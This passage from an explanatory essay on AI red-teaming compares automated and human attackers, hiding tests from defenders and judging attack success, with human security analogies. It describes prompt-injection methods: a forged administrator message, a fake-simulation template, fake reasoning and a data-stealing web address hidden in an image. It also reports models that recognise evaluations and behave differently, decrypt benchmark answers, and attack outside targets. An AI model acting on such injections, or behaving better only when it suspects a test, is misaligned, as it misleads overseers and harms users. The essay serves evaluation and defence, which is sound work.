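GPT-Red practised in a simulation that closely matched the live system and showed which tools the agent called. It then used a forged administrator message to achieve all three goals on the live agent: the price cut, the underpriced new item and the cancelled order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it announced the result in July.

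The test is good evidence that an attack practised on a copy can work on a live product. OpenAI did not report a human attempt for comparison, so the test does not show that GPT-Red attacks better than a person. Pretending to be an administrator is an old trick, and a human fraudster might well have tried it early on.

GPT-Red also depended on people to supply the simulation. A company without a faithful simulation of its own product might spend longer building one than writing the attack.

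### Work that still needs people

People are still useful for long conversations, images and jailbreaks, which are GPT-Red's acknowledged weaknesses. GPT-Red can handle images to some extent. In one scenario, it generated a realistic receipt from a coffee supplier, with a web address for stealing data worked into the design. Other AI attackers, such as Microsoft's, can manage conversations.

OpenAI plans to extend GPT-Red's training in all three areas, so a division of labour based on these gaps may not last long. For now, its win over the contestants doesn't justify removing people from this work, because the contest tested prompt injections, not jailbreaks, and gave the attacker only one turn.

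Red teams may need people for longer to find harms that depend on a culture or profession, because an outsider can fail to recognise them. In one of the contest's scenarios, the attacker had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Anyone who has been told that the deadline matters can see the problem. But a nurse may be the only person on the team who knows which missing line in a patient's notes would be dangerous, and someone who lives in a town may know which false rumour would start a fight there.

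A language model trained on many texts about nursing may generate good goals, but the developer still needs somebody who can tell whether those goals are realistic. Local knowledge that nobody has written down is unlikely to be in the model's training data. This case for human experts is an argument that none of the three comparisons tested.

Local knowledge may help more with choosing which harm to test for than with getting past the model's defences. Switching languages was one of the least successful tactics in the contest, working in 1.9 per cent of the attempts that used it.

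### Gray Swan still pays human attackers

AI companies still pay people to attack their models. In October 2026 Gray Swan launched its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the prize fund of the late-2025 contest. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as the sponsors. A broader contest in spring 2025 paid $171,800. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts in it, of which 62,000 succeeded.

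The company has also held its prompt-injection contest repeatedly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It describes the October event, which Reflection AI co-sponsored, as the most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date. The targets were agents running in the software that surrounds them in finished products.

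Gray Swan also offers an automated attacker, Shade, which developers have used to test leading models. The sponsors had this alternative and still paid for human attackers. That doesn't prove people find attacks that machines miss, because a contest has other benefits. After the 2025 contest, for example, Gray Swan gave the participating laboratories the attacks on their own models to help make those models more robust.

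The 2025 contest provides a good example of what a crowd can contribute. One contestant wrote 63 successful attacks from a single template, telling the target that it was in a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues also found that contestants had their highest success rate, 4.3 per cent of attempts, with fake reasoning, the same technique that GPT-Red discovered.

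A sponsor can't easily tell in advance who will write the next widely useful template. The best performer on Gray Swan's original site, for example, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work, because attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up than attacks on chatbots. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges, training certificates and a way for top performers to join its professional testing projects. Such training will matter more if machines take over the easy attacks that beginners used to learn on.

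### Who should do what

A machine should do most of the attacking when somebody can state the goal in advance and check the result with little effort. Otherwise, a person should begin, and a machine can take over once the goal is clear.

- Give machines the repeated attacks on scenarios that people have already written, because they can keep trying after hundreds of failures.
- Give machines the variations on a new human attack, because a person's time is better spent looking for the next idea.
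- Have people choose the scenarios and harmful goals, because an attacker model has no incentive to pursue a danger that its reward leaves out.
- Give harms that depend on a profession or culture to people who know it, because others may not notice when an attack has succeeded.
- Use both for long conversations, images and jailbreaks, because GPT-Red has had less training in them.
- Let machines rehearse attacks on a copy of a live product, but have a person decide whether to launch one, because real customers may bear the cost of a mistake.
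- Keep some prize money for outsiders who choose their own methods, because one unexpected contestant may find an attack that works almost everywhere.

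## Keeping the defender from knowing it is being tested

A skilled attacker can still produce a misleading result if the defenders know about the attack in advance. They can put their best people on duty and pay closer attention than usual. If they also know what the attackers will do, they can prepare for that attack and neglect everything else. Either way, the exercise overstates how well they normally defend.

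### Four wins at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex at Oak Ridge makes parts for American nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. A live test of its guards cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site simulated attacks on a computer and staged only some of them. On 26 June 2003 it staged four. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, so when they won all four, the site manager suspected that something was wrong and ordered an inquiry.

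According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two guards due to take part in the test had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that a defender could tell from certain events which attack was under way. After the first attack, the secret order of the remaining targets also spread among the lower ranks.

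Wackenhut, which employed the guards, defended the preview in a news story from the time, *U.S.: Nuclear Plant Cheated During Drill*. The company said that the two were filling in for absent supervisors who had reviewed the same material two weeks earlier, and that the exercise was never a surprise drill, because its purpose was to improve the computer simulations. That is a poor defence, because guards who know the plan will probably do better than simulated guards who don't, which makes the simulation look too pessimistic.

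The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described the cheating alleged since the mid-1980s, which had continued under a series of contractors. Some of it required only knowing that a test was coming. Managers replaced less prepared guards with better-prepared ones, and kept relief staff armed and on stand-by, which could add six or seven defenders. Guards took the batteries out of their laser sensors, or covered the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

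Other practices depended on details of the attack. A guard would follow the attackers while they toured the site and note what they looked at. Guards parked trucks where they could use them as cover while shooting. About three weeks before an exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, managers reportedly told guards the building, the target, the exact number of attackers and the location of the diversion.

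The inspectors found the testimony compelling, but they had no documents to support it. Two Wackenhut employees denied passing on secrets. They said that training concentrated on the site's weakest points, which the tests also targeted, so a colleague might have mistaken ordinary preparation for cheating. This could explain some of the training, but not the mud on the sensors. One of the two employees also acknowledged that guards had tampered with the equipment years earlier.

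The June 2003 leak was discovered because the manager had a forecast to compare with the result. If the simulations had predicted four wins, probably nobody would have investigated.

### Some warning is unavoidable

A completely secret raid on armed guards would be reckless, because they might shoot the attackers. The guards who take part have to swap their live ammunition for laser gear while other guards protect the real uranium, so the people on that shift will know that a raid is coming. The organisers can still hide the target, the method and perhaps the exact time.

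They can also limit what guards do with the warning. After Wackenhut's managers learned about the stand-by guards, they introduced a "snapshot", in which they recorded where the guards were at a given moment and started the exercise from those positions. Analysis using new laser equipment could help reveal some kinds of tampering, but nobody had done it for the two tests the inspectors reviewed. The inspectors also questioned whether Wackenhut should plan exercises in which its own guards took part.

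Secrecy remained hard to maintain. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes another test at Y-12 whose materials reached the guards in advance. Inspectors had come to examine the site's security after a real breach in July 2012.

### Recognition without a leak

A language model can work out from the test itself, without being warned, that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test that asked the model to find obscure information on the web. People often post the answers to such tests online, and a model may come across them while searching. But in some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers itself.

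If word of a test leaks, an investigator can trace the leak to a person and restrict what that person sees. It is harder to stop the defender from recognizing the test, because the clues are part of the scenario, such as an unlikely request or company files that contradict each other.

Suspicion can be the right response from a defender. A model that notices a planted instruction and ignores it has done what its developer wanted, like a guard who spots an intruder. The test result is misleading only if the model noticed something that a real attack would lack, or behaved more carefully because it thought someone was grading it.

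### Measuring what the model has noticed

The simplest method is to read the model's reasoning and count how often it mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest setting. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

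Counting mentions gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Researchers can instead show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked a model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the output would go to a user or a grader, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

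AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript has a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself make the model suspect a test. AUROC partly corrects for this, because raising every score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, but the question might raise some scores more than others. A model could also conceal that it has recognized a test. The results also depend on which transcripts and questions are used. Every judge found transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 more like real use than those written by other models, and a set of questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another.

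Another method examines signals inside the model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for examining these signals review each transcript from its automated audits, and a judge then scored the evidence from one to ten. A score of six or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested appeared to have influenced a specific choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

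Astra's 50.6 per cent and Mythos's 43 per cent measure different things, so they do not show which model is more aware. Both are high enough to raise doubts about a good test result. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and there were only three days for testing.

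### How an automated attacker gives itself away

An attacker model can make its tests easier to recognise by repeating itself. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld full results from a set of tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model had often said that it was being tested, and the set consisted of many variants of three basic scenarios, so Anthropic assumed that the model recognised the tests even when it didn't say so (quoted in Willison, 2025).

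The guards at Y-12 passed on what they had learned after the first attack. A model normally starts each run with no memory of the last one, but similar scenarios share the same clues, so each variant may give it another chance to notice the same mistake. Training a model on known attacks can also teach it to recognise their scripts.

An implausible scenario can also alert the target model that it is being tested. Anthropic's Petri, a free tool released in October 2025, looks for misbehaviour by the target itself, such as deceiving a user. According to Anthropic, a researcher writes a short "seed instruction" about what to test. An auditor model then plans a scenario and acts it out with the target, and a judge scores the transcript. In the original version, the auditor had to invent the company, the user, the files and the output of every tool, and a mistake in any of them could reveal the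 test.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter, a model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Researchers also revised the seed instructions by adding specific names and places, removing language suggesting that nobody was watching, and moving opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation. On Claude models, the new instructions cut awareness of being tested by a median of 21.7 per cent, the filter by 37.2 per cent, and the two together by 47.3 per cent. These figures count only awareness that the models put into words, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about unspoken awareness.

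The changes led several models to take fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, probably because some of them missed the opportunity to act. An obvious temptation may reveal the test, but if the temptation is too subtle, the target may behave well only because it missed it. Testers therefore need to check that the target saw the opportunity before they count its good behaviour as a pass.

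Realism filters also can't remove every clue that a scenario is a test. Anthropic distinguishes clues in the environment, such as inconsistent tool output, from clues in the task. For example, a test of whether a model will resist being shut down has to threaten a shutdown, which would be unusual in ordinary work.

Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the filter is off unless the tester turns it on.

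### Borrowing from real use

The auditor has less to invent if it can use real material. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and codebases. They ran 50 audits in which the target was told to fix a program that could not pass one of its tests, and not to change the tests. They then showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real work, and asked it which was the audit.

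The judge mistook the audit for the real work in 4.6 per cent of pairs with the original Petri and in 32.8 per cent with the real material. A judge that could not tell them apart would be wrong about 50 per cent of the time. The shutdown scenario was much harder to disguise. The real material alone left the figure near zero, rewriting the instructions raised it to 15.0 per cent, and doing both raised it to 19.3 per cent.

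Some real conversations also look like tests. When the same judge compared real but harmful requests with ordinary coding requests, it tended to pick the harmful ones as fake. This limits how realistic a test of extreme behaviour can seem. It also means a model that behaves better whenever it suspects a test may do so in some real emergencies.

Dish, a later addition to Petri, runs the target inside the software it would run in when deployed. Anthropic says this makes the setup far more realistic.

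OpenAI goes further by replaying real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has a new model continue them. For Astra, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. When a judge had to pick the real continuation from each pair, it chose Astra's over the original 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Astra still mentioned being tested in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76 per cent.

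Replays are good at showing how a model will handle the kind of work people already give it. They are less useful for rare emergencies or new attacks, which may not appear in the records. Outside testers are more independent of the developer, but they may have to use less realistic scenarios because user conversations are private and, as OpenAI acknowledges, laboratories usually cannot share them.

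### Does recognition change behaviour?

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change what the model believes without changing the task. In November 2026 an independent tester was surprised to find that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the scenarios in a new set of tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes how the tester then took a scenario in which the model did cheat and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covered one scenario, and the author calls it very tentative.

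Other researchers have suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. In an Anthropic experiment that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research discusses in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing signals for "fake or suspicious content" made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less and misbehave more. A similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, summarised in the notes *Evaluation Awareness*, made the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. These results fit the idea that recognising tests had been improving the models' behaviour. But a signal for suspicious content may also help a model notice that a real request is harmful, in which case suppressing it would cause misbehaviour even if recognising tests had no effect.

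Several results suggest that awareness of being tested has little or no effect on behaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the audits became more realistic, although even the improved audits were usually recognisable. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more than earlier models, with only "modest behavioral effects" so far. In OpenAI's replays, Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was 57 per cent, so spoken awareness doesn't explain the improvement, although unspoken awareness still might.

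Models can also do worse in a test than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six handled them worse in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for moved the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false.

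This may explain part of the disagreement. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned a test, but it also said that the test measured behaviour, which strongly hinted at what the graders wanted. At Y-12, too, knowing which building the mock raid would target could help guards more than knowing its date. Testers may still be able to hide the purpose of a test when they can't hide that it is happening.

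A guard who knows about an exercise has good reason to perform well, but a model may misbehave because it thinks nothing is real. The UK AI Security Institute met this problem when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and it often considered whether the world was simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly decided that the targets were fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But the institute noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. Astra might make the same mistake, and the institute was running further experiments to measure how much this belief affected its actions.

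## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

In May 1942, aboard the battleship *Yamato*, the Japanese navy played through its plan to capture Midway as a tabletop war game. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet commander's chief of staff, ran the game and acted as chief umpire. In the game, American bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers while the carriers' own planes were away. An umpire, Lieutenant Commander Okumiya, threw dice, ruled that nine bombs had hit, and listed *Akagi* and *Kaga* as sunk. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which left *Kaga* sunk and *Akagi* slightly damaged. *Kaga* reappeared in the next part of the game. A month later, American aircraft sank both carriers in the real battle.

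The story comes from a 1951 book by Okumiya and Mitsuo Fuchida, a pilot who led the attack on Pearl Harbor and also attended the game. No records of the game survive. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) treats Fuchida with caution, noting that he falsely claimed to have been at the Japanese surrender. His reliability is disputed, however, and Polmar (2017), in *Commentary*, sided against one of his main critics in a quarrel about Pearl Harbor. A hobbyist's blog post, *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), notes that the book's other author was the overruled umpire, and suggests that the two men may have wanted to shift blame for the defeat onto Ugaki. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* gives a different version, in which the player commanding the Americans set much the same ambush as Admiral Nimitz later did, and the umpire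 ruled it "impossible". The blog traces a similar story to a 1946 pamphlet whose author got it second-hand.

Even if Okumiya and Fuchida's account is accurate, Ugaki had a good reason to step in. High-level bombers rarely hit moving ships, and in the real battle the B-17s from Midway hit none. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls the correction "perfectly justified". He is more troubled that the planners seem to have ignored someone at the game who asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet. The blog disputes this too, saying that the fleet had orders to keep half its torpedo bombers armed against ships, and that in a second game later that month nobody overruled the loss of a Japanese carrier.

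One correction therefore doesn't prove that Ugaki rigged the game. The book's claim that he also changed the results of air fighting, always in Japan's favour, is more damaging, because an umpire who corrects only the enemy's lucky throws can make any plan succeed in the game.

Whoever scores an exercise can cancel the benefit of letting red choose its own moves. Red can still lose if the umpire decides that its bombs missed, and the disputed ship count at Millennium Challenge had the same effect. Rubel distinguishes games decided by fixed rules and tables from games decided by umpires. Umpires may work backwards from a result the sponsor needs, so he thinks umpired games can expose flaws in a plan but cannot show who would win. Fixed rules remove that temptation, but under them the nine hits would also have stood.

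### Programs, models and people

When an AI attacker's success leaves a definite trace, such as a secret PIN in the target's reply, a fixed program can judge the attack. The program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it checks only what its programmer thought of. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early researchers often counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply did not open with a stock refusal phrase, so useless rambling could count as a success. In *Agentic Security* (2026), a red-teaming tool reported a large number of jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

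A language model applying a rubric can judge cases that depend on meaning. For example, StrongReject first checks whether the target refused, then rates how specific and convincing the answer was. JADES splits the harmful request into smaller questions, weights them, and scores how well the reply answers them. Such judges can also refuse to assess harmful text, so Mu ran five of them on a model without the usual safety training.

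Human review of samples is the standard for checking the other judges, but it is slow and reviewers don't always agree. On one set of jailbreak replies that Mu used, three reviewers had an agreement score of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reviewers also need a definition of success. Those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted a reply as harmful if the target tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work. StrongReject's designers were worried about such replies, which sound compliant but contain nothing useful.

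### When the attacker learns to fool the judge

Errors from the dice on the *Yamato* were accidental, but an attacker model is rewarded according to the judge's verdict, so training can teach it to seek out the judge's errors. Wallace and colleagues give an example from direct prompt injection. The developer's message told the target never to use emojis, symbols or pictograms, and the attacker, writing as the user, asked for a reply in Chinese. When the target replied in Chinese as asked, the grading program recorded a broken rule. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly used ambiguous edge cases like this.

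An attack that wins because of a quirk in the grader inflates the success rate and can distort training. The attacker learns to look for more such quirks, and a defender that loses points for writing in Chinese may learn to avoid Chinese.

OpenAI's jailbreak rubric had a similar weakness. OpenAI added rules against mere translation and implausible conversations to prevent attackers from cheating the rubric, but these rules stopped only tricks that somebody had already thought of.

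An attack can exploit a judge's errors without any training. Best-of-N, a method in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request with small random changes to the spelling, and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. With that many attempts, it is likely to find a harmless reply that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people also considered harmful.

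If the judge is a language model, the text it reviews can also contain a prompt injection aimed at the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested a range of attacks on judges and defences against them, and found no defence that was best on robustness, ordinary accuracy and cost together. *Agentic Security* recommends passing the target's reply to the judge as clearly marked data, never as part of the judge's instructions.

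### How often judges agree with people

Mu compared six judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. On the first set, which had 400 replies, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3 per cent of the time, StrongReject 89.5 per cent and HarmBench, a classifier trained for the purpose, 88.3 per cent. The second set had 330 replies and left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. JADES agreed with the human labels on 95.2 per cent of that set. The second result is more convincing because JADES's developers built the first set, while the makers of a rival judge built the second.

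The judge from another project, JailbreakBench, agreed with people on 85.5 per cent of the second set. Only 73 of the 330 attacks had succeeded, so a judge that labelled every attack a failure would have agreed with people on 78 per cent. When the JailbreakBench judge labelled an attack a success, it was right 64.7 per cent of the time.

Other checks have found that judges can both overcount and undercount successful attacks. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that its main judge matched the human consensus on 94.8 per cent of 97 replies, and that in all five mistakes it counted a safe reply as a successful attack. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a GPT judge raised few false alarms but agreed poorly with people on the replies of some models. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

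*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. It collected 6,642 human labels and tested four judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where they did little better than chance. HarmBench, which did well in Mu's comparison, was right only 45 per cent of the time on one model's replies to undisguised harmful requests.

The way replies were selected explains part of the difference. People labelled only replies that a version of StrongReject had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals and left replies that were either truly harmful or wrongly flagged. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of these replies harmful, or 22 per cent (it prints the percentages the wrong way round). But Mu's second set also left out refusals, and the best judges did well on it. The two studies also used different attacks, target models and instructions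 to reviewers, any of which might matter. Developers can't safely rely on an accuracy figure from somebody else's test, and need to check the judge on their own attacks and target models.

Adding judges did not solve the problem either. On some requests the four judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with people, which fits the earlier evidence that language models make some of the same mistakes.

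### Why most reported successes can be false

A judge with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the successes it reports. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts on a strong target and 5 succeed. The judge catches 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of failures. On average, it would give these verdicts:

| What happened | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure | Total |
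|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack succeeded | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Attack failed | about 100 | about 9,895 | 9,995 |
| Total | about 104 | about 9,896 | 10,000 |

Only 4 or 5 of the 104 reported successes are real. The judge classifies 99 per cent of all attempts correctly, but a useless program that never reported a success would classify 99.95 per cent correctly.

The judge still saves a lot of work, because people can read 104 transcripts instead of 10,000. But they have to read all 104. If they read only ten, chosen at random, they would have about a 64 per cent chance of seeing no real success, and might dismiss the rest.

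Without that review, the developer would publish a success rate of 1.04 per cent when the true rate was 0.05 per cent. Fixing all five weaknesses would lower the published figure only to 1.00 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from luck. In principle the developer can correct for the judge's errors:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of successes caught − false-alarm rate)

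With the numbers above, this gives (0.010445 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.0005, which is 5 in 10,000. But this estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. A developer who believed the rate was 0.9 per cent would calculate 16 successes in 10,000, and one who believed it was 1.1 per cent would get a negative number. When successes are this rare, reading the flagged transcripts is more reliable than using a formula.

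False alarms do even more harm when a study counts a scenario as broken if any attempt works. If errors were independent, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and 100 attempts per scenario would make a target that never failed appear broken in about 63 per cent of scenarios. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

A second judge can reduce the number of replies that people have to read. *Agentic Security* works through an example with assumed error rates, in which 5 per cent of attempts succeed and a crude program catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 30 per cent of failures. Only about one in seven of the flagged replies is a real success. If a second judge then checks the flagged replies, and it catches 85 per cent of the real successes and wrongly passes 10 per cent of the others, the share of real ones rises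 to 57 per cent. This improvement requires the two judges to make independent mistakes, so two prompts to the same model may give hardly any improvement. The second judge also discards some real successes, which matters if there were only five.

### The successes a lenient judge misses

A judge that is too lenient towards the target causes the opposite problem: it misses successful attacks. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 attempts succeed, and the judge catches 40 per cent of them with no false alarms. It would report 200 successes, a rate of 2 per cent instead of 5. Reviewers who read only those 200 would find every verdict correct and might conclude that the judge was excellent, because the 300 successes it missed would be among the 9,800 attempts that nobody read.

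To find missed successes, reviewers also have to sample the reported failures. A random sample of 100 would contain about three, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 per cent. This works poorly when successes are rare. With 5 successes in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none of those the judge had missed. The tester could instead add known successes to the attempts being judged and count how many the judge catches, although old attacks may be easier to recognise than new ones.

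Some tools produce this leniency through the way they keep records. According to *Agentic Security*, they often count an attempt as failed when the judge could not score it, for example because the target's provider blocked the reply or the reply broke off halfway. These problems are probably more common when an attack is working. If 40 per cent of successful attacks became unscoreable, a judge that caught 90 per cent of the rest would catch only 54 per cent overall. *Agentic Security* found that its own evaluation of PyRIT, Microsoft's free red-teaming tool, involved counting unscoreable attempts as failures, and it recommends reporting them separately.

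### Who writes the rubric

A machine judge doesn't have to please an admiral or earn a promotion, and it has no stake in whether the invasion goes ahead. But it may also lack the judgement that Ugaki arguably showed when the dice gave an absurd result. For example, the program that penalised a reply in Chinese applied its rule exactly as written.

The tested laboratory usually writes the definition of a successful attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish this definition from the judge that is supposed to apply it. If the definition comes from company policy, the right verdict is whatever an expert reader of the policy would decide. A company could then lower its success rate by narrowing the policy, without changing the model. A more accurate judge would not help, because it would apply the narrower policy more faithfully.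 In the paper's deliberately silly example, a bad reply is one that contains the word "hibiscus", a definition that is precise but has nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues also argue that two success rates are comparable only if they accurately measure comparable things, so rates from laboratories with different policies may be weak evidence of which model is safer.

The laboratory also decides which verdicts people will check. When people checked GPT-5.6's one apparent failure against the competition's human-written attacks, they found that the attack had not succeeded. That correction was justified, as Ugaki's may have been. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous cases and errors in labels or rewards sometimes make a perfect score impossible. But errors can also favour the target, and rechecking only the attacks reported as successful can never raise the success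 rate. A laboratory could guard against this by publishing the rubric before the test and having outsiders choose which verdicts to recheck, including some for attacks reported as failed.

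## Getting unwelcome findings to people who will act

Once someone has confirmed that an attack worked, the finding still has to reach a person with the power to act on it. The tester may never write it down, or someone may keep it from the decision-makers. The decision-makers may overrule it, or they may keep it from the public, so that customers and outside experts cannot judge the response.

These failures can occur separately. General Kernan answered Van Riper's complaints about Millennium Challenge within weeks, for example, but the public waited more than twenty years for the memo. (Leaders may also accept a finding and then leave the weakness unfixed, as they have with flaws in American weapons, but that is a different problem.)

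### The airport red team

After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated airport security in the United States, set up a red team. It had four to eight members at a time, who tried to get past airport security without being recognised. The FAA's local offices also ran tests, but to be fair to the airlines, they put a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where the X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team hid its fake bombs among other objects, as a terrorist might.

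Bogdan Dzakovic, who joined the team in 1995, alleged that FAA managers had deliberately suppressed its findings to protect the airlines. The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated. The Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures from federal whistleblowers, reported the results to the President:

| Allegation | Result |
|---|---|
| The FAA grossly mismanaged the red team and failed to use its findings to improve security | Upheld, along with a substantial danger to public safety |
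| Managers deliberately suppressed bad results | Not upheld |
| Managers told the team not to return to airports that did badly | Not upheld, because follow-up tests were not the team's job |
| The team dropped types of test that airports kept failing | Not upheld by the team's statistics |
| The team's manager ordered agents to give advance notice of visits | Confirmed for one type of baggage scanner, but failures rose slightly afterwards |
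| The manager had a damaging remark left out of a report on San Juan airport | Not upheld: he denied it, and a colleague could not recall the remark |
| An official had unfavourable data left out of a study of screening software | Not upheld, because testimony conflicted, though the study had other irregularities |

The red team's reports reached FAA headquarters, which sent airlines letters of correction and fined some of them. But headquarters didn't track whether anyone had fixed the problems. It also didn't routinely send copies of the letters to the red team or to the local offices that were supposed to follow up.

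In 1996, the FAA red team planned to send 60 suitcases with fake bombs through X-ray machines in Frankfurt. Screeners missed the first 13, the FAA gave the airlines a few months to improve, and screeners then missed another 18. The FAA ended the test there, and Dzakovic cited the lack of any follow-up as evidence of a cover-up. The inspector general replied that managers had expected and wanted bad results because they hoped to persuade Congress to pay for better scanners. A regional manager had also used the X-ray images to train the screeners and had met a senior German official, but nobody told the red team.

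A claim that was "not upheld" may still be true. Dzakovic said that the advance notice had also covered other kinds of test, and he offered a witness. The witness agreed to an anonymous telephone interview but then withdrew, citing fear of retaliation. Dzakovic also argued that failures rose after the order because most agents had ignored it and the test objects had become harder to recognise.

The Special Counsel thought suppression and neglect had the same result, since either one seriously compromised security. Passengers were in the same danger either way, but the remedies differ. A system that tracks each recommendation until someone responds will help an agency that loses reports. It will do little to stop a manager who wants to suppress them, because that manager can mark the recommendations as resolved. The new Transportation Security Administration adopted such a system, and even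 Dzakovic conceded that it was "doing well" at passing on results.

It also barred every former member of the red team from its covert tests, supposedly to prevent further mismanagement. The Special Counsel objected that the investigation had blamed managers higher up, and that the agency had not said what happened to those managers. Dzakovic called his new job "make-work". Other testers could easily have concluded that reporting a problem was bad for their careers.

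Dzakovic later said in *The Paul Revere Forum* that the attacks of 11 September could and should have been completely avoided. The official findings show that screening was poor and that the FAA had known this for years, but not that better screening would have stopped the hijackers.

### Warnings before 7 October 2023

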